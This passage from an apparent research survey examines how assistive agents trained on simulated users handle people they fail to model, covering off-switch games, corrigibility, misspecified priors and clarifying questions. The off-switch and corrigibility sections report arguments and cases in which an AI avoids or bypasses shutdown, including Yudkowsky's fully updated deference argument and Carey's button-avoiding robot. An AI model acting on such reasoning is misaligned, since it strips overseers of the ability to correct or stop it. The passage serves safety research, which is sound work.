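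Language-model assistants may adapt better to real users than the robots and game-playing agents in other experiments, which got almost all their information about people from training. A language model is first pretrained to predict enormous quantities of text, much of it by people describing what they like, complain about or need. If a blind user asks for tables to be written out as sentences because her screen reader garbles them, the assistant may respond correctly even if no simulated user mentioned a screen reader.

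The way developers train these models can preserve some of this knowledge. Training often maximizes the reward $r$ minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$:

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x, y)] - \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

The policy that does best by this measure gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}.$$

The trained model can therefore still give an answer that the starting model might have given, even if simulated users seldom rewarded it. But the penalty applies only to conversations that occur during training, so how the model's replies change in other conversations depends on how the effects of training generalize.

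Some results support the hopeful view. Singh and colleagues showed an ordinary chat model a persona's past choices, without further training, and its answers beat the ones it gave without seeing those choices 63.2% of the time. On a simpler task, explaining things to people at five levels of education, the same approach won 92.4% of the time. So the model could already use evidence about a person. In the study by Suh and colleagues, the original assistant did as well with people as the version trained with a role-player, so the extra training brought no benefit that people could detect.

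The models in these studies had also received their developers' usual training in following instructions, so we can't credit the results to pretraining alone. Most of the models were also small. Those in the studies by Suh, Singh and Xuan and their colleagues had about 3 billion parameters. A much larger model might contain more information about unusual people and require less training with simulated ones.

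The simulators are the best reason to doubt that pretraining on human text prepares an assistant for real users. They also come from models pretrained on extensive human text, including plenty of rude, vague and exasperated customers, yet they wrote politely and volunteered their order numbers. A model that has learned about many kinds of people won't necessarily use that knowledge, because later training can give it strong habits. Models playing users also responded poorly to being told how people behave. Similarly, an assistant might be able to describe a screen-reader user's needs and still reply to her with a table out of habit.

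An experiment could separate what pretraining covers from what the simulators cover. Researchers would pick a preference that few people have, such as wanting tables written out as sentences, and recruit real people who have it. With these people, they would compare the original assistant with two versions trained on simulated users. Some of the simulated users would have the preference in one version's training, and none would in the other's. Both versions would have the same number of simulated users and the same amount of training.

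| What these people find | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All three assistants serve them equally well | The original model already covered them |
| Both trained versions are equally good, and better than the original | Practice with other simulated users was enough |
| The version that practised with the preference is clearly the best | They depend on coverage by the simulators |
| The version that practised without it is worse than the original | Training on simulated users weakened what the model could already do |

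To test whether pretraining explains the first result, researchers could train small models from scratch with and without text that mentions screen readers. They would also need to vary how the person expresses her wish, because a model that adapts when she states it outright may fail when it has to infer it from the answers she picks. In ordinary use, many people never explain what annoyed them. The experiment would also need participants chosen because they don't match the personas, whereas Singh and colleagues recruited people who did.

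## Does letting the person correct or stop the agent make up for a missing preference?

A screen-reader user who keeps getting tables can tell the agent to stop. If this always worked, gaps in the simulated population would matter less, because the people it left out could correct or stop the agent whenever it went wrong. Some researchers hope that an agent won't need a special rule to allow interruptions. An agent that is unsure what a person wants already has a reason to let her interrupt, because the interruption tells it something about her wishes.

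### Why an unsure agent gains from an off switch

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study this question with a small game in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot is considering an action that is worth $u$ to a human. The human knows $u$, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can act without asking the human, switch itself off (worth 0), or defer. If it defers, it proposes the action and waits for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

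The robot's aim is to do well by the human. Without her help, it can expect $\mathbb{E}[u]$ from acting and 0 from switching itself off, so the best it can do is $\max(\mathbb{E}[u], 0)$. A rational human allows the action if $u$ is positive and stops it if $u$ is negative, so deferring gives whichever of $u$ and 0 is larger. Since $\max(u, 0)$ is never less than $u$ and never less than 0, its average can't be less than either average:

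$$\mathbb{E}[\max(u, 0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[u], 0).$$

Deferring is strictly better if the robot thinks $u$ could be either positive or negative. This holds even if the robot is 99% sure the action is good, because a rational human will stop it only in the remaining 1% of cases.

Real people make mistakes, and then the robot has something to lose by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. If the robot's belief about $u$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, its gain from deferring is

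$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(u)] - |\mu| \Pr(C),$$

where $\pi(u)$ is the probability that the human allows an action worth $u$, $\pi'$ is the slope of $\pi$, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The slope is large if her decisions depend strongly on $u$. As the robot becomes certain, $\sigma^2$ shrinks to zero and takes the first term with it. What remains is the cost of her mistakes, so a robot that is certain defers only to a human who never makes any.

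The human also has to know enough to judge the proposal. In *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) show that when the AI has information the human lacks, the best joint strategy sometimes has the AI avoid shutdown, even if the human is perfectly rational.

### Leaving out the bad case

Suppose an agent believes that $u$ is +1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1, and that people make the wrong decision 10% of the time. Acting at once is worth $0.9 - 0.2 = 0.70$. If the agent defers, the human allows a good action 90% of the time and fails to stop a bad one 10% of the time, so deferring is worth

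$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.1 \times (-2) = 0.79.$$

The agent therefore defers. Now suppose that nobody in its training was ever harmed by this action, so its prior leaves out the bad case. It then sees only the risk that someone will stop a good action by mistake:

| Probability of the bad case | Value of deferring | Value of acting | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.79 | 0.70 | Defers |
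| 1% | 0.89 | 0.97 | Acts |
| 0% | 0.90 | 1.00 | Acts |

A real person for whom $u$ is −2 loses 2 when the agent acts. If the agent had deferred to her, she would have lost 0.2 on average, because she sometimes fails to stop it.

The middle row shows that giving the person's actual preference some probability isn't enough either. In this example the agent defers only if it gives the bad case a probability above about 5.3%, so it also overrides people whose preferences are inside the support but rare.

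A person with a rare preference can still stop the agent by repeating an order to stop. Suppose the agent hears each order before it decides whether to obey. If it initially gives the bad case a probability of 1%, one order raises that to about 8%, and the agent carries on. A second order raises it to 45%, and the agent stops, provided it treats the two orders as independent evidence. If the initial probability is zero, a hundred orders change nothing, because the agent attributes every one to error.

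But the prior that matters here is the prior over $u$, which covers only how good this action is for her, not her reasons. The heating assistant has no hypothesis about boiler noise, but some of its simulated people find 20 degrees too warm. They would also want the boiler off when the room is at 20, so the assistant may let the occupant who hates the noise stop it, even though it is wrong about why she wants to. The off switch fails her only when few or no simulated people would have objected to the same action.

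### Orders that no listed preference explains

In the off-switch game, the agent's uncertainty is assumed. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that learns from a person's orders while deciding whether to follow them. In each round, the person orders one of several actions, usually but not always a good one. An action's value is a weighted sum of its features. The robot estimates the weights from all the orders so far and takes the action with the highest estimated value.

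With the right features, a robot that learns what a person wants can do better than one that always obeys, because it can recognize a mistaken order and do what the person meant. As it learns, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person.

Milli and colleagues then gave simulated robots the wrong number of features. A robot with extra, irrelevant features was more obedient than one with the right features, and did just as well in the long run. A robot with missing features was less obedient than it should have been, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. It could explain an order only by the features it had or by human error, so it attributed to error whatever the missing features would have explained.

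Milli and colleagues also point out that a robot that acts on its own estimate will never follow an order if no weights would make the ordered action the best choice. Suppose a robot controls the volume of a stereo and values the settings quiet, medium and loud at $-\theta$, 0 and $\theta$. It prefers loud if $\theta$ is positive and quiet if $\theta$ is negative, and no value of $\theta$ makes medium the single best setting. If someone who likes medium orders it, the robot will turn the volume up or down instead, however often they repeat the order.

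Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period to catch such cases. The robot obeys the first few orders, ten in their experiment. For each order, it ignores other evidence about the person, finds the weights that make that order most probable, and checks whether it would have followed the order using those weights. If any weights make an order the best choice, these will too, so frequent disagreement suggests that a feature is missing. In that case, the robot obeys all later orders. In simulations, robots with this check did better than robots without it when features were missing, and no worse when none were.

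The check works only if the robot can tell the person's orders apart. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that treats a better and a worse action as the same action. The person always orders the better one. The robot predicts her orders perfectly and passes the trial period, but then performs the worse action forever, so it never shuts down if shutting down was the better action.

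### A shutdown button that the agent can avoid

Carey's main examples concern a robot whose reward function may contain a mistake. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 to the human and a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. One robot in ten has a sign error that makes it calculate the risky action's value as $2 + 52\theta$. Because this is always more than 1, the faulty robot takes the risky action regardless of its orders. When $\theta$ is 1, the human loses 50. This happens in 5% of games, so these losses average 2.5 across all games, which is more than the 2 she can gain at most in any one game.

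Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates no benefit from obeying it. Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same problem. If we change the example so that the robot has the right formula but its prior leaves out $\theta = 1$, the robot is certain that the risky action is worth 2, and it ignores a person for whom the action is worth −50.

If the designers hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the human can do well again by ordering the safe action and then a shutdown. She gets 1 from working robots and 0 from faulty ones, for an average of 0.9. But if a faulty robot can take a route where the button doesn't work, it will, and she will suffer losses again. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes working robots shut down too, so the human gets nothing. If the reward exactly matches what the robot would have earned by carrying on, the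 robot is indifferent, and even a tiny benefit from avoiding the button, such as reusing its parts, is enough to make the robot avoid it.

### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about $u$ only by deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has made this into a general objection, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference. He argues that an uncertain agent does better to refuse shutdown, keep studying the person until it has learned all it can, and then do what it thinks she wants. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection and includes an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible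 AI and helped develop the off-switch game.

In the worked example, deferring to a person who errs 10% of the time is worth 0.79. If the agent could instead learn $u$ by watching her, it would act only in the good case and earn 0.90. It would therefore rather avoid being switched off while it watches. Yudkowsky adds that the agent can foresee this, so it has a reason to resist shutdown long before it has finished learning.

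More evidence removes the agent's uncertainty about what the person wants, and with it the reason to defer. If the agent's prior is right, this does the person little harm, since an agent that learns that an action's value to the person, $u$, is −2 will not take the action. But if the prior excludes the person's preference, the agent becomes confident in the nearest preference the prior allows, which is wrong, and has no reason to let the person correct it.

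Russell replied that Yudkowsky's example requires an agent that is certain of something terrible, which could happen only if its designers gave every better hypothesis a probability of zero. Yudkowsky answered that the agent doesn't need to be certain, because an agent stops learning when it no longer expects further evidence to be worth gathering. The assistant that never offers z is a small example of this, because none of its hypotheses makes trying z look worthwhile.

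The article concludes that they disagree mainly about whether the agent could end up with a wrong model of the person that no evidence can correct. This is hard to settle for a superhuman AI with a carefully chosen prior. But an agent whose prior comes from a list of simulated people does end up with such a model when the real person's preferences aren't on the list, so Yudkowsky's objection applies to it.

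### What the agent learns from a correction

Being able to stop the agent is useful to a person even if the agent misunderstands her. But the agent also treats the stop as evidence of what she wants, and it may draw the wrong conclusion.

Suppose the occupant who hates boiler noise likes the room at 21 degrees. At ten in the evening, with the room at 20, she switches the boiler off so she can sleep. Her assistant thinks there is an 80% chance that she likes 21 and a 20% chance that she likes 18. In its human model, people who like 18 switch the boiler off at this point 90% of the time, and people who like 21 do so by mistake 10% of the time. After one evening the assistant is 69% sure that she likes 18, and after two it is 95% sure. Switching the boiler off gives her quiet nights, but the assistant now lets the flat get cold in the afternoon, when the noise wouldn't have bothered her.

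Adding noise to the list of hypotheses might not be enough. A correction is a choice, and its meaning depends on what else the person could have chosen. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, examine what happens when a robot is wrong about those alternatives. Their robot assumes that a person with preferences $\theta$, choosing from a set of options $C$, picks option $c$ with probability

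$$P(c \mid \theta, C) = \frac{e^{\beta r_\theta(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r_\theta(c')}},$$

where $r_\theta(c)$ is the value of the option to her and $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks good ones. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she never noticed the cheaper one. The robot assumes that she saw both and infers that she likes flashy packaging and high prices.

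The heating assistant could make the same mistake if its app had a "quiet hours" setting that the occupant had never found. It would assume that anyone who disliked the noise would have used that setting, so it would treat her switching the boiler off as evidence that noise was not the reason, even though it was.

Freedman and colleagues tested five kinds of mismatch between the options a person really has and those the robot assumes. A simulated person demonstrated a route across a grid with patches of lava, and the robot inferred what she cared about. The researchers measured the robot's loss, which is how much worse it did than a robot that knew her real options. The median loss was zero for all five kinds of mismatch, so the mistake often did no harm. The average loss was at most 0.23 for four of the kinds but 2.06 for the fifth, and the worst case was 24.7.

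In the bad class, the robot assumes the person could have taken a better route than any she had, and it also overlooks some of the routes she did have. In one case, her only choices were two long routes through lava, and she took the slightly better one. The robot overlooked the worse route and assumed that shorter routes with less lava had been available, so it concluded that she wanted a long walk through lava, when she actually wanted to avoid one.

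These experiments used demonstrations instead of corrections, and the options were mostly drawn at random. The robot's prior included the person's true preferences, so its assumptions about her options caused all the damage. A person outside the training distribution may have preferences the prior lacks as well as options the robot misjudges. The Minecraft study, in which the assistant learned well from broken blocks, left little room for either problem because the goals were assigned and the controls were simple.

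Freedman and colleagues suggest designers should err towards assuming people have many options, since this did slightly better than assuming the options people actually had when the best option was open to both the person and the assistant. This wouldn't help the occupant who never found the quiet hours, because the assistant already assumes she has an option she doesn't know about.

### Keeping the prior broad

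To address these problems, Russell proposes an agent that starts from a weak prior and narrows it only gradually, while acting cautiously, asking permission and continuing to observe. Milli and colleagues' results partly support this, because extra features did little harm while missing ones did a lot. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. The paper leaves open whether designers could choose priors that inherently favour deferring.

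Broader training helps an off-support person only if it covers her case. But designers don't have to list every reason she might object, because deferring depends on $u$ and not on her reasons. They could train the agent with simulated people who object to ordinary actions for reasons it can't observe, and who are worse off if it continues. In the worked example, such people would have to make up more than 5.3% of those for whom the agent considers the action.

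Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a designer who builds a robot for a population of unknown customers. The robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches how much is actually unknown. If the designer makes it less certain than that, it defers more readily but achieves less, and this loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

Russell also argues that a prior can leave out a person's true preference and still be good enough. If it includes a preference whose pursuit would give people 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably still be much better off than without help. This is reasonable if the agent settles on that preference. But an agent using Bayes' rule may settle on one that serves the person much worse, as happens with the woman who loves z, who gets only two thirds of what she could have had.

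### Treating the person as a teacher

Another response is to learn more from each action the person takes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* shows how a robot can do this if it assumes that the person chooses her actions partly to inform it.

In its example, a human and a robot are building one of two shapes, and two blocks are already stacked. Shape 1 needs both remaining blocks at the side, while Shape 2 needs one at the side and one on top. The human places a block, then the robot places the last one.

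Suppose the human wants shape 1 and puts her block at the side. An ordinary robot assumes that she is simply building efficiently. Someone who wanted shape 2 could have started with either block, so she would have chosen the side half the time. If the robot's prior probability for shape 1 was $b$, it is now

$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - b)} = \frac{2b}{1 + b}.$$

With $b = 0.2$, this is one third, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. If she had started on top, she would have spoiled shape 1 herself. Whenever $b$ is below one third, she cannot get the shape she wants.

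A robot that treats her as a teacher assumes she considers how it will interpret her block. If she wanted shape 2, she would know that a block at the side might mislead the robot, so she would put hers on top. A block at the side therefore means shape 1. If she reasons this way reliably enough, the robot becomes practically certain of shape 1 even if $b$ was 0.01.

Letting the person correct the robot is a remedy for people who are rare but inside the support, meaning that the robot gives their goal some probability at the start. The paper calls the robot corrigible because the human can convey and achieve any goal on the robot's list, whatever the robot believed at first. If the robot's belief $b$ in a goal starts at zero, correction can't raise it.

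Suppose a third person wants a tower, with both remaining blocks on top. If she places hers on top, the teacher-reading robot is sure that she wants shape 2. If she places hers at the side, it is sure that she wants shape 1. In both cases it puts its own block at the side, and reading more into her actions makes it more confident in the wrong shape.

Adding the tower to the list would break the guarantee. The proof requires each goal to have its own best actions, which no other goal shares and which the person can take without any loss. She has only two actions, so three goals can't each have their own. In a game with $10^{400}$ possible houses, one move can't single out the house she wants, although several moves together might.

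The paper also assumes, as is usual, that both players know the prior. The human needs it to predict how the robot will interpret her actions. A real person doesn't know which goals her assistant considers or what probability it assigns to each, so she can't be expected to choose the most informative action. The paper argues that interpreting actions this way makes a robot more responsive to people even when its model of them is inaccurate. It supports its results with calculations on the block example, not experiments with human participants.

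### Making shutdown a rule

Carey instead concludes that an agent should accept shutdown even if its beliefs about the person are wrong. He proposes a small, separate module that detects shutdown commands and overrides everything else. It should be simple enough for engineers to verify, and the rest of the system should have no incentive to remove it.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) formalizes this idea by splitting the agent's objective into five parts: deferring to humans, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing the task. The parts are weighted so that no gain in the task can make up for a loss in deference. Making access to the switch a separate objective also addresses Carey's robot that bypasses the button. The paper proves a limit on the probability of violations that holds even if the agent has learned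 each part imperfectly.

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September 2026, applies the same principle to the company's own models. It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the code is meant to guide model development from 2027 on, so there is no evidence yet of how well models will follow it.

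A rule of this kind helps an off-support person more than either of the other replies, because it works even if the agent is certain that she is mistaken. If the agent in the worked example must always ask first and obey the answer, the person for whom $u$ is −2 loses 0.2 on average instead of 2. Everyone for whom $u$ is +1 loses 0.1 on average, because they sometimes stop a good action by mistake. On these numbers, the rule raises the average only if the action harms more than 5.3% of real people. The threshold is the same as before, but it now applies to the real population instead of the agent's belief about it. Designers who don't trust their own estimate of that share, or who care more about preventing large losses than small ones, have reason to adopt the rule even if their estimate is below 5.3%.

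The rule still depends on the agent recognizing an order to stop. A physical button sends the same signal whoever presses it, but in conversation someone might write "forget it" or complain without giving any instruction. Simulated customers complain less than real ones, so a model that learned to accept shutdown from simulated users could miss such a message. A rule meant to work for everyone can therefore fail when real users behave differently from simulated ones.

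Also, stopping the agent only prevents harm. It gives the person 0, which is better than −2 but may be much less than she could have had. The woman who loves z is better off accepting her assistant's offers of x than switching it off, and the assistant never learns about z.

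## Can an agent tell that a person fits none of its simulated principals, and what should it do then?

To offer z to the woman who loves z, the assistant has to notice that she is neither type A nor type B. Her answers provide evidence of this, since she refuses x 40% of the time and type A people refuse it only 20% of the time.

### What a posterior leaves out

After 12 approvals and 8 refusals of x, the assistant is 99.6% sure that she is type A. It would be just as sure after four approvals and no refusals, because each refusal cancels one approval. But type A people approve four offers out of four 41% of the time, and 12 or fewer out of 20 only about 3% of the time. So the posterior is the same for a history that fits type A well and one that fits it badly.

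This happens because Bayes' rule divides by the total probability of the history, which makes the probabilities of the known types add up to one, however badly they all predicted the person. Type A gets nearly all the probability here because type B predicted them far worse.

*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) shows the same effect with a simulated robot arm that a person steers from a keyboard while the robot helps. The robot was given two possible goals for the person, and the researchers moved the arm efficiently towards a third. Neither of the two goals explained the movement well, but one explained it better than the other, and the probability the robot assigned to that goal quickly rose to 1. A robot that takes over in proportion to this probability would have left the person no control.

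### Checking predictions, and what false alarms cost

A predictive check compares what the person did with what the best-fitting type would usually do. If $X$ is the number of approvals a type A person gives to 20 offers of x, then

$$P(X \le 12) = \sum_{k=0}^{12} \binom{20}{k}\, 0.8^k\, 0.2^{20-k} \approx 0.032.$$

This probability of a result at least as extreme as the real one is called a p-value. If the woman who loves z keeps approving 60% of offers, she will have approved 30 of the first 50, and the p-value will have fallen to about 0.0009. By then, the odds of type A over type B will have risen to about a million to one.

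Some failures are even easier to catch. In the example from Albrecht and colleagues where the agent picks the wrong direction forever while expecting to succeed, it mispredicts its teammate at every step.

The designers have to decide how low the p-value must be before the agent reacts. Suppose that 1% of people love z, that everyone else is type A, and that the assistant offers only x:

| | 20 offers, alarm at 12 approvals or fewer | 50 offers, alarm at 34 or fewer | 50 offers, alarm at 30 or fewer |
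|---|---|---|---|
| Type A people who set off the alarm | 3.2% | 3.1% | 0.09% |
| People who love z who set off the alarm | 58% | 90% | 55% |
| Share of alarms that come from people who love z | 16% | 23% | 86% |

After 20 offers, about five in six alarms are false. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the assistant does next. If 20 offers remain, a person who loves z would approve about six more of them if the assistant learned about z. Since only 16% of alarms are right, learning about z after an alarm would gain about 0.9 approvals on average. That may justify asking a short question, but it doesn't justify switching off, because each type A person would then approve 16 fewer offers.

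An assistant that ran the check after every offer would raise more false alarms than the table shows, because each check is another chance to flag an ordinary person who has just refused several offers in a row.

### Testing a model of a teammate

In most interactions, though, the probabilities that a type predicts change from step to step. *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019) presents a test for such cases. The test uses the hypothesis about a teammate to generate imaginary records of what the teammate might have done in the same situations. It then scores the imaginary records and the real one by how well they match the hypothesis. One of the scores divides the predicted probability of each action taken by that of the most likely action. If the real record's score is far from the imaginary records' scores, the p-value is low and the agent rejects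 the hypothesis.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy simulated 1,000 encounters of 10,000 steps each between agents with randomly generated behaviour. The agent's hypothesis about its teammate was correct in half the encounters and wrong in the rest. With suitable scores, the test was right at nearly every step, and 50 imaginary records were enough even when the teammate had 20 possible actions. But a score that only counted how often the teammate took each action was very poor at detecting wrong hypotheses, because all these random teammates take every action about equally often in the long run. Raising the rejection threshold from 1% to 5% improved accuracy on wrong hypotheses by a few percentage points and reduced it on correct ones by a similar amount.

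The test worked less well with teammates that react to the agent. In 78 simple two-player games, it rarely rejected a correct hypothesis but often failed to reject a wrong one. Some of a teammate's behaviour appears only after particular moves, which the agent may never make. When the agent moved at random, the test caught many more wrong hypotheses. It still missed many when neural networks controlled the teammates, partly because two such networks can differ only slightly.

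The same applies to the assistant that only ever offers x. Suppose it offers z three times. Type A people approve all three offers 0.8% of the time and people who love z do so 73% of the time, so three offers of z separate the two groups better than 20 offers of x. A type A person approves 1.8 fewer offers on average than if all three had been x. The offers of z are very informative for an agent that checks its predictions, but wasted on one that only updates its odds between A and B. A real assistant has far more than one untried option, too many to test each of them on everybody.

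No people took part in these experiments, and an average over 10,000 steps is weak evidence of how well the test works in the first 20.

### Doubting the model instead of the person

Roboticists have built a similar check into the human model itself. It uses $\beta$ from the formula of Freedman and colleagues, which measures how reliably a person picks good options and is zero for someone who acts at random. Designers usually fix $\beta$ in advance. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot that estimates it continuously. The paper interprets $\beta$ as a measure of how well the model fits. When a person's movements make little sense under the model, the estimate falls and the robot's predictions spread over more places.

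Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated a small drone that had to cross the room without hitting them. When people walked around a coffee spill that the drone's model didn't include, the drone that estimated $\beta$ kept further away from them than drones with a fixed high or low $\beta$, and reached its destination sooner. When people walked to a place that wasn't on the drone's list of goals, the drone that estimated $\beta$ kept about the same distance as the others but arrived several seconds earlier. When the model was complete, estimating $\beta$ didn't make the drone perform worse. These results are encouraging, but the drone only had to avoid people, not work out how to help them, and the people in the recordings couldn't react to it.

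*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to a robot that learns what a person wants. The robot arm moved a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. It was programmed with three things a person might care about: moving efficiently, keeping the cup close to the table, and keeping it away from a laptop. The robot estimated $\beta$ for each of 19 ways to weight these features. If $\beta$ is low for all 19, none of them explains the person's behavior.

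Twelve people guided the robot's arm by hand. When the researchers asked them to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations produced a high $\beta$ for the right weights. When the researchers asked them to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, $\beta$ was low for all the weights.

In a further study, 12 participants pushed the arm while it was moving to correct either the height of the cup or its tilt. In half the tasks, the robot had no feature for what they were correcting. With a fixed $\beta$, it treated every push as evidence about the features it did have, so a push meant to straighten the cup could change how close the arm stayed to the table. The robot that estimated $\beta$ ended up significantly closer to the behaviour participants had to teach, and it did no worse when it had the right feature. Participants also reported less unintended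 learning. But they didn't rate it significantly better at completing the task or at understanding how they wanted it done, and estimating $\beta$ gave it no way to learn a missing feature.

### Alarms for trained networks

An agent built as a single trained network may include a learned model of the person, even though it has no list of hypotheses to test. PALM's decoder, for example, predicts the person's next movement. A large prediction error could be a sign that the person fits none of the simulated principals. No model predicts even familiar people perfectly, so designers would first need to measure the usual error on simulated people kept out of training.

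However, a small error wouldn't prove that the agent can help. PALM placed the held-out people in roughly the right part of its map but still served them badly, so designers would also need an alarm that detects when the policy is failing.

Grau-Moya and colleagues offer one way an agent might detect something its training did not cover. In their main experiments, an agent chooses one of two urns, each holding ten marbles, and draws a marble from it. Green marbles earn a point, white ones earn nothing and red ones lose a point. Twenty networks that differ only in their starting weights learn to estimate the value of each choice. Their estimates are similar for familiar colours but differ for new ones, because their training did not determine what a new colour is worth.

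Another network learns what to do about the disagreement. It receives only the average and spread of the 20 estimates, not the marbles, so it can't just memorize colours. It trains on urns that also contain blue marbles, which the 20 networks never trained on. The researchers then tested the whole agent with yellow marbles, new to every network. The agent tended to avoid urns with many yellow marbles if blue ones had lost points in training, and to choose those urns if blue ones had earned points. A similar experiment in a small grid world showed the same pattern, and the cautious agent there also collected slightly fewer of the valuable green marbles.

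So designers can train an agent to respond to its own ignorance, but its response depends on the unfamiliar cases in its training. They could hold some simulated principals out of the first stage of training, then use them to teach the agent to ask questions or proceed slowly when its networks disagree. This would help only people whose behaviour makes the networks disagree. The woman who loves z probably isn't one of them, because her answers to x resemble those of many type A people in training.

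### False alarms and silent failures

Suppose a type A person is distracted and answers two thirds of all offers by tossing a coin. She approves x 60% of the time, the same rate as the woman who loves z. The assistant could not tell them apart by offering x, no matter how many times, even though it needs a new hypothesis only for the woman who loves z. It could tell them apart by offering z, because the distracted woman would approve 40% of the time and the other woman 90%.

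Bobu and colleagues encountered this problem with real people. They asked participants to keep the cup close to the table, which the robot had a feature for. Most people lowered the cup gradually, but the robot's formula favored lowering it immediately and then moving it along just above the table. To the robot, a single ordinary demonstration therefore looked like a poor attempt at every goal it could represent, and the preference became clear only when it combined all 12 demonstrations.

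Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell whether the error is in the list of preferences or in the model of how people act on them. It therefore can't distinguish a preference shift from a behaviour shift, which need different remedies. If an occupant turns the dial to 30 because she thinks the room will warm faster, the heating assistant needs a better human model, while an occupant who hates the noise of the boiler requires it to add noise to its list of preferences.

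The pattern of deviations can help distinguish carelessness from either kind of shift. A careless person's mistakes tend to scatter, while a person with an unlisted wish or an unusual habit tends to depart from the predictions in the same way each time. An estimate of $\beta$ alone loses this information because it reduces all deviations to a single number.

A person can also behave as predicted while wanting something else. In another experiment by Bobu and colleagues, participants again kept the cup away from their own bodies but began from a different position. Some of their movements happened to avoid the laptop too, and the robot became confident from these that people wanted to protect the laptop. Checking predictions can't reveal this error as long as both wishes lead to the same movements, and the error does no harm until the laptop is moved.

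Such errors become more likely as the set of hypotheses grows, because some hypothesis will fit almost any single demonstration. Bobu and colleagues consider this a fundamental limitation, and their only remedy is more data and more varied data. Training on a wider range of simulated principals therefore leaves fewer people out, but makes it harder for the agent to notice those it still leaves out. The problem may be worst for language models, which can find a plausible reading of almost any message.

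### Assistants that ask questions

A chat assistant can ask what a person wants, and several papers from 2026 study how it should choose its questions. One of them, *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, gives a language model a set of possible preference profiles with their probabilities and has it propose the one question that would best reveal the user's preferences. Another version lists individual preferences instead of profiles, and the user may have any subset of them. That version covers people who combine familiar preferences in an unfamiliar way, but not people whose preference isn't on the list.

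The form of the question can exclude people too. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) uses as a baseline a model told to offer fixed levels such as "brief/moderate/detailed". These are quick to answer, but a screen-reader user who needs tables written out as sentences could truthfully choose "moderate" and still get a table. Similarly, if the assistant asked the woman who loves z to choose between x and y, she would probably say x, and the assistant would become more confident that she is type A.

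*What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?* (2026) proposes that an assistant's uncertainty should determine both what it asks and when. Users could limit the number of questions, postpone them, or correct the assistant's picture of them with remarks such as "only when I am alone". The paper also points out that some uncertainty never goes away, because a person may have no fixed preference between two options or may decide on grounds the assistant can't observe. An assistant that took all lasting uncertainty as a sign that it was missing a hypothesis could keep questioning such a person indefinitely.

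The number of questions a model asks isn't a reliable sign that a person fits none of its simulated principals, because it depends heavily on the model. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) gave three models the same prompt for tasks in which the robot's understanding of the task didn't match the human's. Mistral-Small-24B asked six questions on average, Qwen3.5-27B asked four and Gemma-4-26B asked two. Most of the questions were about how the mismatched plans related to the person's goals. Fewer than a fifth of Qwen's questions were only about the goals themselves.

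### Responding to an alarm

An agent that suspects a mismatch has several options, which demand different things of the person:

| Response | What it needs | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Act cautiously | A default that is safe for most people | Slower or weaker help, including after false alarms |
| Hand back control | A person who can do the task herself | Her effort |
| Ask an open question | A way to use an answer that fits no known type | An interruption |
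| Add a feature or a goal | Examples that show what is missing | Time spent teaching |
| Adapt to her behaviour | Behaviour that reveals what would help | Poor service in the meantime |

Researchers disagree about what a cautious agent should do in this case. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest falling back on the plan with the best worst case, the rule that led to everyone getting plain rice. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot should stop and ask if it is doing a task jointly with a person, but that an assistive robot that receives only occasional corrections may discard those it can't explain. Discarding them is dangerous for a person who fits none of the simulated principals, because her most important corrections may be the ones the robot can't explain. Milli and colleagues took the opposite approach with a robot they tested in simulation. It has a trial period, and once it suspects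 that its model is missing a feature, it obeys all later orders. Obeying is safer if the person is competent and unusual, and discarding corrections is safer if she is pushing the robot by accident.

Zurek and colleagues let the estimate of $\beta$ decide how much control the person gets. In its simplest form, the estimate for a goal is

$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{tk}{2E},$$

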